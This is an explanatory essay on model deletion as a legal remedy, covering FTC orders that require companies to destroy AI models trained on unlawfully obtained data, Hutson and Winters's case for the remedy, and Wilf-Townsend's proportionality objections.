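# Hutson and Winters on deleting AI models built on unlawful data

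## What model deletion is and how regulators have used it

Model deletion is a legal remedy that requires a company to destroy both unlawfully obtained or used data and the AI models it built with that data. It is also called algorithmic disgorgement, algorithmic destruction or model destruction. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, first imposed it in 2019. Jevan Hutson and Ben Winters argued for wider use of the remedy in "America's Next 'Stop Model!': Model Deletion", a paper they presented at the We Robot conference in September 2022 and published in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review* in 2024. The FTC had issued three such orders by the time of the conference and at least ten by January 2025. The two main objections to the remedy are that destroying a model can be out of proportion to the wrong and that deletion is hard to carry out and check.

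### Why erasing the data leaves so much behind

A model is the result of a computer program adjusting itself to a body of data. In *The Deletion Remedy*, law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) uses the example of a model that learns to read handwritten numbers. During training, the model predicts which number an image shows, and the program adjusts a large set of internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the errors. The weights then determine the model's output for any image, including images it has never processed. The company that trained the model can therefore erase every training image without affecting how well the model reads handwriting.

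The weights are also expensive to produce. Wilf-Townsend cites estimates that training cost about $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who holds the weights can largely reproduce what the model does without paying for the training again.

An order to erase only the data therefore leaves the company with the model it trained on that data. Wilf-Townsend thinks such an order still has some value, since the company can no longer train new models on the data. But the old model can be used to help train new ones, which reduces that loss, and he estimates that the company keeps some, "or maybe most", of the value of its wrongdoing. The share presumably depends on why the company wanted the data. A firm that planned to sell the records themselves loses a good deal by erasing them, while a firm that wanted a face recognition product may lose very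 little.

People whose data was used to train a model have their own reasons to care about it. Some models memorise parts of their training data. Researchers at Google extracted more than 10,000 passages, word for word, from ChatGPT, and language models have output names and addresses in this way. A model can also infer things that nobody disclosed, such as a person's health or sexual orientation, even about people who were not in the training data. The law professor Tiffany Li calls this lasting effect an "algorithmic shadow". A fine does not remove it, and if using the model costs the company nothing further, the company will pay the fine and keep using the model.

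### Cambridge Analytica, and the companies that kept their models

The first model deletion order came from a case in which data was taken specifically to build a model. In 2014 the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica worked with Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who had an app on Facebook. Phillips describes their work in *Opinion of the Commission*, the FTC's 2019 ruling on the case. Paid volunteers answered survey questions and let the app read which Facebook pages they had "liked". Kogan trained an algorithm on both until it could predict personality from the likes alone. He could then score the volunteers' Facebook friends, who had neither answered the questions nor used the app. Some 250,000 to 270,000 people took part, and the app collected the profiles of 50 to 65 million of their friends.

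Half of the participants at first refused to give the app access to their Facebook data. The app then began telling them that it would not download their names or other identifying information, but it collected their Facebook user IDs. The FTC found this deceptive under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Facebook had demanded deletion after press reports in December 2015, and Kogan and a Cambridge Analytica affiliate had certified that they had deleted the data. The FTC found that other people or firms still held the data, models based on it, or both.

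The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 required Cambridge Analytica to destroy the data and "any information or work product, including any algorithms or equations," that came from it "in whole or in part". The company had ten days from the order's effective date to do this, and thirty days to confirm it in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The order exempted material that a government agency wanted kept or that the law required the company to keep.

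The Cambridge Analytica order was a weak precedent because the company, which had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018, never answered the complaint, so the FTC took the allegations as true and ruled by default. Phillips's opinion is clear that the company did not consent, although Wilf-Townsend calls the ruling a consent order. Kogan and the company's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, did settle, and the FTC required them too to destroy any work product that originated from the data.

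That year the FTC let companies that were still in business keep what they had built from the data. On July 24, 2019, the day it issued its complaint against Cambridge Analytica, it also settled with Facebook for $5 billion. The Facebook case included charges about face recognition, but the FTC did not ask the company to give up technology it had derived from the data. In September the agency fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent, and again let the company keep its models. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented. He thought the fine was too small to punish Google, and pointed out that the data had made YouTube's predictive algorithm more valuable, a gain that would "not be reversed" by a payment. Part of his objection was that an agency that relies on fines has to estimate what a model is worth to a very large company and then fine it more than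 that.

### Everalbum and Kurbo

In 2021, Everalbum became the first company with a working product to receive such an order. It ran a photo storage app called Ever and used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition, which it marketed to businesses as Ever AI and later as Paravision, according to the JOLT Digest. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about whether they could keep their photos out of face recognition and whether it deleted their photos when they deactivated their accounts.

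The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum introduced wording that several later orders share. Everalbum had to destroy any "Affected Work Product", meaning "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from Ever's users. It had thirty days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts, and ninety days to destroy the models and its face embeddings (numerical descriptions of individual faces). It had to provide a separate sworn statement for each of these three deletions. The order runs for at least twenty years and lets the FTC demand records and further sworn reports at ten days' notice.

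Everalbum could keep a user's face embedding if that user gave express consent within the ninety days. The clause on models has no such exception, so the company had to delete any model trained on Ever users' data, even if many of those users would have been happy to let the company keep it. This difference matters for the later argument about proportion.

Chopra welcomed the order. In a statement quoted by Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, he wrote that it made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He said commissioners had previously voted to let lawbreakers keep technologies that "derive much of their value from ill-gotten data", and he called the new order "an important course correction". Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and it waived its right to have a court review the order.

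The next order extended the remedy to children's data. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo offered a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The app recorded what they ate, what they weighed and how much they exercised, along with their names, email addresses and birth dates. The FTC alleged that the companies collected this data without properly notifying parents or getting their consent, in breach of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which protects children under 13. According to the complaint, the sign-up page encouraged younger children to claim to be over 13, and hundreds of them later corrected their birth dates in the app and kept using it. The companies also kept the data indefinitely unless a parent asked them to delete it.

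A federal court approved the settlement on March 3, 2022. WW and Kurbo paid a $1.5 million penalty. They had thirty days to destroy the data of any child whose parents had not by then received notice and consented. The law firm Wiley Rein's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes the clause on models, which covers any developed "in whole or in part" with children's data from the Kurbo program. The companies had ninety days to destroy these models and confirm under penalty of perjury that they had done so.

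It is unclear whether Kurbo had any models to destroy. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* that the FTC had not alleged that Kurbo trained any algorithm on the data, and that the settlement identified no models. While the Everalbum case centered on the misuse of photos to build face recognition, the deletion clause in the Kurbo settlement looks more like a precaution, or the start of standard settlement language.

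### The later orders

The FTC later used the clause against companies in quite different businesses. Wilf-Townsend collects the wording of seven more orders, which brings his list to ten companies, not counting the settlements with Kogan and Nix.

| Date of order | Company | What it had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Ring (home cameras) | Models or algorithms developed from the review and annotation of customers' recordings, unless deletion is "technically infeasible" |
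| June 2023 | Edmodo (education technology) | Models or algorithms developed with the unlawfully obtained data |
| February 2024 | Rite Aid (pharmacies) | Data, models or algorithms derived from customers' photos and videos |
| April 2024 | X-Mode (location data) | Models, algorithms and derived data developed with specified data |
| June 2024 | Avast (security software) | Models, algorithms or software based on specified data |
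| January 2025 | Gravy Analytics (location data) | Similar wording to X-Mode |
| January 2025 | Mobilewalla (location data) | Similar wording to X-Mode |

The Ring and Rite Aid orders depart from this pattern. Ring's is looser because it makes an exception where deletion is technically infeasible, while the Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum orders let a company keep a model only where a government agency or the law called for it. Rite Aid's extends the remedy to harm from a system's use, whereas the earlier cases concerned how a company got or kept its data. The FTC's complaint was that the chain used biased face recognition in its shops and the system misidentified customers as criminals.

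The FTC's 2023 order against Amazon over its Alexa voice assistant did not require model deletion, though lists of model deletion orders often include it. The FTC charged that Amazon had used recordings of children's voices to train its voice recognition and had deceived parents about deleting them. The order provides that once Amazon deletes recordings as the law requires, it may not "subsequently use such information for the creation or improvement" of its models or tools. As Wilf-Townsend points out, this limits future training but lets Amazon keep its finished models. Kurbo, by contrast, accepted a model deletion clause even though the FTC had not alleged that it built a model.

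The FTC has considered making its practice more regular. It raised the idea of a remedy that would stop companies profiting from unlawful practices in their use of automated systems in an August 2022 early notice about possible rules on commercial surveillance. As of 2025, Wilf-Townsend had found no statute, regulation or agency guideline specific to model deletion, and no court ruling on it. Others have begun to ask for model deletion, including Texas, in a biometric privacy suit against Meta, and copyright owners suing AI developers.

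### Since January 2025

Regulators outside the United States have also taken up model deletion. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said in its Opinion 28/2024 on AI models that those regulators can order a model erased if doing so is proportionate. In January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the payments company Alipay to destroy a scoring model built with data about customers of Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service.

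The largest recent children's privacy settlement in the United States required a payment, with no model deletion announced. On August 21, 2026, TikTok and its parent ByteDance agreed to pay $400 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to end a COPPA suit that the Justice Department had brought in 2024, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. They must pay $300 million at once and $100 million when a court lifts an earlier consent decree against Musical.ly, TikTok's predecessor, according to the law firm Pearl Cohen's client note *TikTok and ByteDance Agree to Pay $400 Million* (2026). The department cited TikTok's stronger safeguards for young users and the changes in its ownership and management. The department specified no action against the company beyond the payment, according to DW.

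The children's advocacy group Fairplay, in its *Statement on the DOJ’s $400 million settlement with TikTok & ByteDance* (2026), calls the deal a "huge disappointment" and says that it places TikTok under no new obligations while freeing it from the monitoring that the 2019 decree required. Fairplay is not a neutral source, but its account fits what the department announced. If it is right, any model that TikTok trained on the data of children under 13 stays in use, which is the outcome Chopra objected to in the YouTube case seven years earlier.

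Five days later Meta settled with 51 attorneys general, whose case did raise the question of training directly. According to MLex, they had argued that Meta was breaking COPPA by continuing to train its machine learning and generative AI models on children's personal information, even after disabling accounts because they belonged to children. The California Attorney General described the settlement's main terms as measures to protect children on Instagram and Facebook. In return, the states released legal claims against Meta. The FTC did not sign, as ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta Settlement Built an Age Assurance Architecture* notes, and the release binds only the attorneys general who joined.

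## What Hutson and Winters argue and propose

Jevan Hutson and Ben Winters were practising lawyers when their article came out in 2024. Hutson was an associate at the law firm Hintze Law in Seattle, and Winters led the AI and Human Rights Project at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group in Washington. Their conference draft, Hutson and Winters (2022), *America's Next "Stop Model!"*, was subtitled "Algorithmic Disgorgement", a term that FTC officials also used but that the two already had doubts about. Disgorgement usually takes money from a wrongdoer, which a court or agency can pass on to the victims. A model deletion order requires a company to destroy the model, and nobody receives anything. They also found "algorithmic" misleading, because the disputes they had in mind were mostly about models. By publication they had changed the subtitle to "Model Deletion". The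 FTC was changing its vocabulary too, and Wilf-Townsend points to the phrase in its February 2024 press release about Avast.

Hutson and Winters argue in *America's Next "Stop Model!"* that harmful models "can and should be broken", and that companies that cause harm with them should have to delete "significant portions" of what they built, including datasets, algorithms and models "affected by the illegally acquired data". It is unclear from this whether they want the remedy to cover harmful models built on lawful data. "Harmful" could describe any model that hurts people, but their two opening examples are both about data: a company that misleads users about whether their photos train face recognition, and an app that trains nutrition models on children's data without parental consent. The FTC's Rite Aid order came close to the case of a harmful model built on lawful data in the year the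 article appeared.

### Why they want the model destroyed

Hutson and Winters start from the principle that companies collecting data illegally should not profit from "either the data or any algorithm developed using it". Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, set out this principle with two co-authors in a 2021 law journal article. She had explained the reasoning in a speech that February. When a company sells a product deceptively, the FTC routinely makes it give up the money that customers paid. In a privacy case, customers may have given the company data instead of money, and its gain is the model.

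Hutson and Winters also argue in the draft that the harms of such models are layered and hard to trace, so a remedy has to be comprehensive. They rely on the law professors Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove, who sort privacy harms into seven kinds, from physical and economic injury to discrimination and loss of autonomy, and find that courts often fail to recognise them. If a court does not recognise an injury, it will not award much for it, and the company goes on using the model. Destroying the model stops further harm without anyone having to trace it to a particular person, though it does not help people the model has already harmed.

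They expect the remedy to work mainly by deterrence. Slaughter summed up the intended message to companies as "Not worth it." In the published article, as Wilf-Townsend quotes it, Hutson and Winters write that model deletion would "disincentivize wanton data extractionism" and so weaken surveillance capitalism, the business of collecting personal data to predict and influence what people do. A company can plan for a fine, but a deletion order can take away its product. In the draft, they explain more fully that a company whose main model depends on tainted data would have to start again from nothing, and that some companies would not survive. The trigger could be as small as an out-of-date privacy policy that did not tell users their data would train a model.

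In a 2019 article on remedies for harm done by robots, Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey warned that remedies designed to change human behaviour may not work when a machine does the harm. Hutson and Winters offer model deletion as a partial answer in their draft. The threat of deletion changes what developers decide to do, and a deletion order removes or alters the machine itself.

The deterrent effect of model deletion is so far a prediction. A company has to weigh the size of the loss against the chance of suffering it, and because the FTC let Facebook, Google and Amazon keep their models, a large developer could reasonably conclude that the risk was low. Hutson and Winters would presumably reply that this is why the FTC should use the remedy more often, and they may be right.

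The threat of deletion should also lead companies to keep track of their data before any investigation begins. A company can lose a model built only partly on unlawful data, so if it doesn't know which data went into which model, it cannot tell which models it could lose or show that a particular model was built without unlawful data. The International Association of Privacy Professionals similarly warns in *Explaining model disgorgement* that a company with no documented trail for its training data has "tripped at the starting line" if an order ever comes.

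However, a company might also have an incentive not to keep these records, because an enforcer would use them to work out which models to destroy. Hutson and Winters insist in the draft that poor records must not protect a company. This is one reason they want the law to require data provenance (records of where training data came from and which models used it) instead of leaving it to companies' self-interest.

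Their last reason is that model deletion "levels the playing field for law enforcement". A technology company knows how it built a model and what the model earns, and the agency investigating it usually does not. The agency would have to estimate the model's value to set an effective fine, but not to order its deletion. Hutson and Winters concede that the agency still depends on the company to identify the models. In the draft they also claim that deletion makes cases quicker and less exposed to politics, but that benefit seems to come more from the clear legal duties they propose separately than from deletion.

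### Their answer to the charge that deletion is blunt

By 2022, critics had called the remedy a blunt instrument, and in the draft Hutson and Winters partly agree. They reply that a blunt remedy need not be careless or misguided. Companies collect huge amounts of data because they benefit from it, and a remedy strong enough to remove that incentive will hurt them, which in Hutson and Winters's view is what makes them accountable.

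This is a good answer to the complaint that deletion is harsh, but a weaker one to the complaint that it is harsh on the wrong companies. Cambridge Analytica set out to get data by deception, and few people would mind if losing the model hurt it. By Hutson and Winters's own account, a company that forgot to update its privacy policy would face the same order, and deterring others does not by itself make that fair.

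Hutson has since described a more graduated approach that keeps deletion as an option. In *Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 article on machine unlearning (techniques meant to remove the influence of chosen data from a model without retraining it from scratch), Hutson, Whitney and Conrad argue that the remedy should match the gravity of the harm or the unlawful use. A regulator might require targeted unlearning in one case and destruction of the whole model in another. They also warn against letting an incomplete technical fix replace accountability.

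### Who could order it

In the draft, Hutson and Winters describe two ways for the FTC to obtain model deletion. It can negotiate a settlement, as it did with Everalbum and Kurbo, or it can go to court against a company that has violated one of its final orders. The second route takes longer because the FTC must first obtain the order. It files a complaint with its own administrative law judge, who hears the evidence and can order the company to stop what it is doing. The company can ask the commissioners to review the decision and then appeal to a federal court. If it loses and later violates the order, Section 5(l) of the FTC Act lets a district court fine it, issue injunctions and grant other equitable relief (remedies based on what is fair in the case). Hutson and Winters think this relief could include deletion.

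The Cambridge Analytica order fits neither description, because the company did not settle and had not broken an earlier order. The FTC included deletion in the order that ended its own proceeding. That implies a broader power, and Slaughter claimed one, basing the remedy on the FTC's power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law".

Section 13(b) of the Act would offer a more direct route because it lets the FTC ask a federal court for a permanent injunction without first going through its own proceeding. Courts had long let the agency recover money this way too, but a federal appeals court ruled otherwise in 2019. The Supreme Court settled the disagreement in April 2021 in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*.

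The case concerned Scott Tucker, a payday lender whom the FTC accused of deceiving borrowers. According to Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the trial court relied on Section 13(b) both to bar him from future violations and to order him to pay $1.27 billion in restitution and disgorgement. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the section did not authorise the payment. The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* lists the three reasons in Justice Breyer's opinion: the section mentions only injunctions, its wording as a whole supports the same reading, and so does the structure of the rest of the Act. The Court said that an injunction is different from an order to pay. A note by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), explains that to recover money the FTC now has to use Sections 5 and 19, which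 require it to obtain a cease and desist order in its own proceeding first.

Whether the FTC can still seek model deletion under Section 13(b) after *AMG* depends on whether deletion counts as monetary relief. The 2022 draft is inconsistent on this point. In the part on the FTC's authority, Hutson and Winters say the agency can no longer seek deletion under that section. Later they treat deletion as especially useful after *AMG* because it is not monetary. Wilf-Townsend takes the second position. He notes that the Court left the FTC free to seek forward-looking, non-monetary orders, and argues that an order to destroy a model qualifies because it stops future use and requires no payment. He cites pages 136–37 of the published article in support, which suggests that Hutson and Winters had dropped their first position by 2024.

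Wilf-Townsend's reading seems better. Losing a model may cost a company a great deal, but so may many ordinary injunctions, such as an order to stop selling a product. The FTC's own language could still cause it trouble in court. If officials say that deletion takes away past gains, a company will answer that this is disgorgement by another name, which *AMG* rules out under Section 13(b). Calling the remedy "model deletion" and defending it as a way to prevent further harm avoids some of that risk.

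No company has yet made the FTC defend its authority to order deletion. Wilf-Townsend writes that the agency settles almost all of its privacy cases, so there is very little case law on what it can do. A company may accept a deletion clause because it wants the investigation to end or has no model worth protecting, so its consent does not show that the FTC could have won the same order in court. Hutson and Winters want lawmakers to write the remedy into law partly to protect it from a legal challenge.

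Hutson and Winters also want other enforcers to seek deletion. They argue that state attorneys general can probably do so under state consumer protection laws, although none had when the draft was written. Texas later did, in its suit against Meta. Among federal agencies, they point to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices unfair, deceptive and abusive practices in consumer finance and enforces laws on credit reports and lending discrimination. The bureau might have authority over a company that used unlawful data in a credit scoring model.

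The case for the Securities and Exchange Commission is weaker. In the draft, Hutson and Winters note that the SEC regularly obtains disgorgement, including a record $3.59 billion in 2020, and that Congress strengthened this power after the Supreme Court narrowed it. But the power is over money, so it supports model deletion only if deletion is a kind of disgorgement, and Hutson and Winters had doubts about that.

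Private litigants have a more explicit legal basis for seeking destruction than the FTC does, at least in copyright. The draft only sketches their position, mentioning laws on the use of a person's name or likeness and Illinois's biometric privacy law. Since then, the *New York Times* has asked a court, in its 2023 complaint against OpenAI, to order the destruction of every language model and training set that includes its articles. The newspaper relies on a clause of the Copyright Act that lets courts destroy items "by means of which" someone can reproduce unlawful copies. The clause permits destruction but does not require it, while the FTC Act does not mention destruction at all. By February 2024, the law professor Pamela Samuelson had counted four similar requests among 16 copyright complaints about generative AI.

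Model deletion appeals to privacy plaintiffs because they may not have to put a value on their loss. Wilf-Townsend observes that courts are reluctant to value such losses when, for example, a shop sells its customers' data in breach of its own terms. Some plaintiffs cannot get a hearing because they cannot show the kind of injury that gives them the right to sue. Someone who can plausibly argue that a company's model still threatens them is in a better position, even if damages for past harm are uncertain. They would still need a legal claim that the company had broken a law.

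### What they want lawmakers to do

Hutson and Winters propose that Congress and the states write model deletion into law. Following the law professor Tiffany Li, they consider making it either a remedy, which a court or agency can order after someone has proved a violation, or a right, which individuals can invoke themselves. Li argued for a right in *Algorithmic Destruction* (2022), calling model deletion a "privacy right to be included in privacy laws". She accepted that this would burden companies but thought the burden would make them more careful with data. In their draft, Hutson and Winters leave both forms open and suggest that either could also go into anti-discrimination and intellectual property law.

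An agency that seeks deletion as a remedy can choose its cases and leave a valuable model alone if the violation was trivial. A right to deletion would give that decision to everyone whose data the company used. If the right covered the whole model, any one of millions of people could have it destroyed, and large models would be unlikely to last long. A workable right would probably have to cover only the person's own data or its influence on the model, which is much less than the FTC's orders cover.

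Hutson and Winters think a deletion law would need to be accompanied by clear privacy duties, and they use Kurbo to show why. Under Section 5, the FTC has to prove that a practice was unfair or deceptive, which leaves a lot to argue about, and a majority of its commissioners must agree. COPPA is more specific, so an investigator can check whether a company notified parents and got their consent. In the draft, Hutson and Winters credit these plain rules for the strength of the Kurbo settlement. The FTC had succeeded without such rules against Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum, but Hutson and Winters regard those as unusually blatant cases that had been in the news for months. They want strong enforcement to be routine, but the United States has no equivalent of COPPA for adults.

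The Kurbo example supports a narrower conclusion than they draw from it. Clear duties made it easier to establish that the company had broken the law. They did not show that it had a model built on the data, and the FTC never alleged that it did. For that an investigator needs to know what happened to the data after the company collected it, and several of the draft's other proposals are meant to help:

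- Data minimisation would limit companies to the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and to keeping it only as long as they need it. There would be less data to misuse, and collecting too much would itself be a violation that could lead to deletion. A 2022 federal privacy bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, used this principle, and the authors think the FTC could also adopt it by regulation.
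- Audits would test a system for accuracy and bias, while impact assessments would examine broader questions, such as what data a company uses and how it collects them.
- A private right to sue would let people who have been harmed bring a case when regulators do not.
- Data provenance rules would require companies to record where their data came from, what they combined them with and which models they trained on them. The authors consider these rules essential. They suggest that the FTC could impose them through its orders or by regulation, and that California and Colorado could do so under their own privacy laws.

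Lawmakers have since taken up some of these ideas separately. In September 2024 California moved toward Li's individual right with Assembly Bill 1008. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Right to Be Forgotten Is Dead*, the bill lets consumers exercise their existing right to delete personal data against AI systems that can output personal information. This gives people a claim over what a model can reveal about them, but it falls well short of an order to destroy the model because the company trained it unlawfully.

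Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced the CLEAR Act in February 2026. The bill resembles the provenance proposal but concerns copyright. Companies would have to disclose the copyrighted works they used to train AI models, and copyright owners could sue developers that did not, according to IPWatchdog's *CLEAR Act Would Establish Notice Requirements for Copyrighted Works in AI Training* (2026). Owners could at least use these notices to find out which models to ask a court about.

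Another Senate bill would ban training AI models on personally identifying information and give people a private right to sue. It would also create liability for using copyrighted works. The National Law Review reports that a successful plaintiff could recover actual damages, three times the profits from the misuse or $1,000, whichever was greatest, and could also ask for punitive damages and an injunction. A court might be willing to order deletion in that injunction. However, the bill does not make clear whether it would apply to models that companies have already trained.

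## The objection that deletion can be out of proportion

Wilf-Townsend thinks model deletion is a useful remedy with a serious flaw in its wording. An order that covers every model developed "in whole or in part" with unlawful data amounts to what he calls a "no bad bytes" rule, because one unlawful record among billions is enough to require the model's deletion. The enforcer does not have to show that the record added to the model's value, that the company knew about it, or that it has any connection with what the model does. No one has to compare the model's value with the harm the company did.

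He accepts that the FTC's orders so far have been plausibly reasonable. He worries about the same wording being applied to models trained on a large part of the internet, and about private plaintiffs, who have less reason than a public agency to hold back.

### The limits on disgorgement

FTC officials have defended model deletion as a way to take away wrongful gains, which is the purpose of disgorgement. Wilf-Townsend replies that disgorgement has limits that the FTC's orders leave out. He relies on the *Restatement of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment*, a summary of American law that courts often follow. The Restatement sets the usual amount of disgorgement at "the net profit attributable to the underlying wrong". The claimant must offer evidence for at least a reasonable approximation of that profit, and gains too remote from the wrong do not count.

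Disgorgement can still exceed what the victim lost. A company may earn money from someone's data that the person could never have earned, and disgorgement lets the victim claim that gain but nothing more. The Supreme Court held the Securities and Exchange Commission to a similar limit in *Liu v. SEC* (2020). It ruled that lower courts had gone beyond the remedy's traditional limits, and it confined awards to net profits, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Decision Deepens Circuit Split on Whether SEC Can Seek Disgorgement*.

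Hutson and Winters could answer that they gave up the word "disgorgement" and need not accept its rules. If deletion is an injunction that prevents further harm, nobody has to trace the profit. But Wilf-Townsend notes that courts should grant injunctive relief "no broader than necessary to cure the effects of the harm". A judge who treats deletion as an injunction, and so outside the *AMG* ruling, would still have reason to ask whether a narrower order would be enough.

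### Shakespeare's share of GPT-4

Wilf-Townsend illustrates the problem with the complete works of Shakespeare. Nobody owns the copyright in them, but suppose that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on them and that this turned out to be unlawful. The works run to 884,647 words. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and 75 words make about 100 tokens. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. The calculation is then:

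- 884,647 words × 100 ÷ 75 ≈ 1.18 million tokens
- 1.18 million ÷ 13 trillion ≈ 0.000009%

That is about one token in 11 million. GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million to train, so a proportional share would be seven dollars. Under a "no bad bytes" rule, OpenAI would still have to destroy the model.

The example shows how little unlawful data can trigger the rule. As Wilf-Townsend notes, Shakespeare's 0.000009% share of the training data is not necessarily his share of GPT-4's value, which also depends on the quality of the data and on whether other data could have taught the model the same things. Without the plays, GPT-4 would probably be worse at imitating Shakespeare, though it would still have learned a good deal from the many critics who quote them. Its ability to write software or translate documents would hardly suffer. In other cases, a small amount of data could matter a great deal,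 as with a few thousand medical scans that specialists had labelled by hand.

The share of data is an even worse measure of harm. A person's home address takes up only a few tokens, but a model that reveals it to a stalker could seriously harm that person.

The Everalbum case is nearly the opposite of the Shakespeare one. The company trained its face recognition models on its users' photos and public datasets. Competitors could get the public datasets too, so Wilf-Townsend infers that much of the models' commercial value came from the users' photos. He thinks deletion reasonably approximated the gain in that case, as it did for Cambridge Analytica.

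The clause on models applied whether or not users had consented. If nine in ten users had consented, Everalbum would still have had to delete models that got most of their value from those users' data.

The Shakespeare example also involves only one owner. Removing any single book from GPT-4's training data would make little difference, but removing all the books might make a large one. If every owner has to show that their own work contributed a significant share of the value, a company could take data unlawfully from millions of people and never have to delete its model. Wilf-Townsend argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) that grouped lawsuits can establish harm and assign remedies for a whole group when no individual claim would succeed. That seems right, but it means the outcome of the proportionality test may depend on whether a court lets the owners sue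 together.

### Deterrence and small violations

A penalty far larger than the wrong can discourage useful work. Wilf-Townsend points out that one unlawfully used 500-word blog post could force OpenAI to delete its main models, and that investing in large models would make little sense under such a rule. The threat of deletion would also distort settlements, because the post's owner could demand a sum based on what the models are worth to OpenAI, however little the post was worth or the owner had suffered. The owner of another unlawfully used work could then do the same. An agency might decline to bring such a case, but a private plaintiff who stands to gain a great deal has no reason to decline.

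The supporters' best reply is that deterrence requires a penalty larger than the gain. If enforcers catch only one violation in ten, a company that gives back its gain each time it is caught still comes out well ahead. Wilf-Townsend quotes Hutson and Winters in praise of "strict and punitive enforcement", and he agrees that a low chance of detection can justify a higher penalty. But that penalty should be a multiple of the gain or the harm. Ten times a trivial gain is still trivial, whereas deletion takes away the value of the whole model, which has no fixed relation to either the gain or the harm.

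Supporters of deletion have a stronger argument when they say that fines are too weak, and Wilf-Townsend grants much of it. In theory, a fine would deter as well as deletion if it were so large that a company would rather delete its model than pay. But he sees no reason to think that existing damages come near that level. He adds that deletion would fit well with claims for unjust enrichment, which are based on what the defendant gained rather than what the plaintiff lost.

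The disagreement is narrower than the phrase "no bad bytes" suggests. Wilf-Townsend would delete a model that gets most of its value from unlawful data, and his objection is strongest where the unlawful data made almost no difference. In cases between these, someone has to decide how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data and how much that should matter.

### Wilf-Townsend's test

Wilf-Townsend wants judges and agencies to start by roughly estimating what the model is worth and how much of that value came from the unlawful data. Often they will not need precise figures. Nobody can say exactly how much John Irving's novel *The Cider House Rules* contributed to GPT-4, if OpenAI trained on it, but it cannot have been much. The harder cases involve fine-tuning, in which a company trains a general model further on specialised data. That data may be a tiny part of the model's training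 data but the main reason anyone buys the product.

If the unlawful data supplied most of the value, deletion would usually be appropriate. In a private lawsuit, a company that values its model more than the plaintiff values the model's destruction could still save it by paying the plaintiff not to enforce the order. An agency may feel that it cannot sell permission to keep profiting from a violation, and it does not know what payment the victims would accept. Wilf-Townsend therefore wants agencies to take extra care before they destroy something valuable.

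If the data supplied only a small part of the model's value, the judge would next consider how culpable the company was. Knowing or repeated violations could justify a deletion order that would otherwise be excessive. One of Wilf-Townsend's examples is Amazon. According to the FTC, Amazon repeatedly found over several years that it had not deleted location data as customers had asked, and each time it failed to fix the problem. A company that acted carefully and in good faith would have a better claim to keep its model, especially if the law was unclear when the company trained it.

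The judge would then weigh the hardship to each side. Wilf-Townsend compares the problem to a building that extends onto a neighbour's land. If the intrusion is small, the builder did not know about it and removal would be expensive, courts usually let the building stand and make its owner pay for the land. Similarly, someone who mistakenly takes another person's lumber and makes something from it can often keep the product and pay for the wood.

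He would treat a model in much the same way if the unlawful data was a small and not especially valuable part of the whole, the developer had no reason to doubt that the data was lawful, retraining would be extremely expensive, and the model was unlikely to do the plaintiff much harm. The last condition can outweigh the others. If a model reveals someone's private information and nobody can prevent it, deletion may be right even if the developer was innocent and the data trivial. Courts also start with some bias against the party that broke the law, and they do sometimes order owners to tear buildings down.

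Whether deletion is proportionate also depends on how it affects people outside the case. Other businesses may rely on the model, or it may have scientific or medical value. But it may also be violating the rights of many people who never sued.

Finally, the judge would ask whether a narrower order could deal with the harm. The company could add filters that block certain outputs, fine-tune the model to avoid them, or try machine unlearning. A court could also impose a compulsory licence, under which the company pays the plaintiff whenever the model produces something close enough to the plaintiff's work. The court could set the fee above the market rate to give the company a reason to prevent such outputs. Someone would have to decide what counts as close enough, and Wilf-Townsend suspects that any fixed percentage of matching text would be arbitrary. He concedes that deletion may sometimes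 be the better choice because it is easier to administer.

In a 2025 review of his article for the online journal Jotwell, the law professor Margot Kaminski objects that the first step brings back the valuation problems that made deletion attractive. If an agency has to work out how much of a model's value came from unlawful data, it may be little better off than when it had to set a fine. Rough estimates answer this objection in the easy cases. But a company about to lose its main product has a strong incentive to argue that its case is hard, and it can afford expert witnesses to support that argument.

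Hutson and Winters insist that a company must not escape deletion because it failed to track its data, but Wilf-Townsend's test could let that happen in two ways. Without records, it is hard to attribute the model's value to any particular data. He also treats mere negligence as a reason against deletion, so a company that never asked where its data came from might do better than one that asked and went ahead.

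A court could reduce this problem by presuming that the unlawful data supplied most of a model's value unless the company could use its records to show otherwise. Wilf-Townsend mentions that courts already use presumptions to manage difficult disgorgement calculations. Such a presumption would preserve the incentive to keep records and give a careful company a way to save its model.

### Harmful uses and innocent customers

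Christina Lee, who teaches law at George Washington University, argues that the FTC has been using one name for two different remedies. In a *Scaling Laws* podcast episode about her forthcoming article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, Frazier and Lee (2026) discuss how the Rite Aid settlement extended the remedy to the unfair use of a system.

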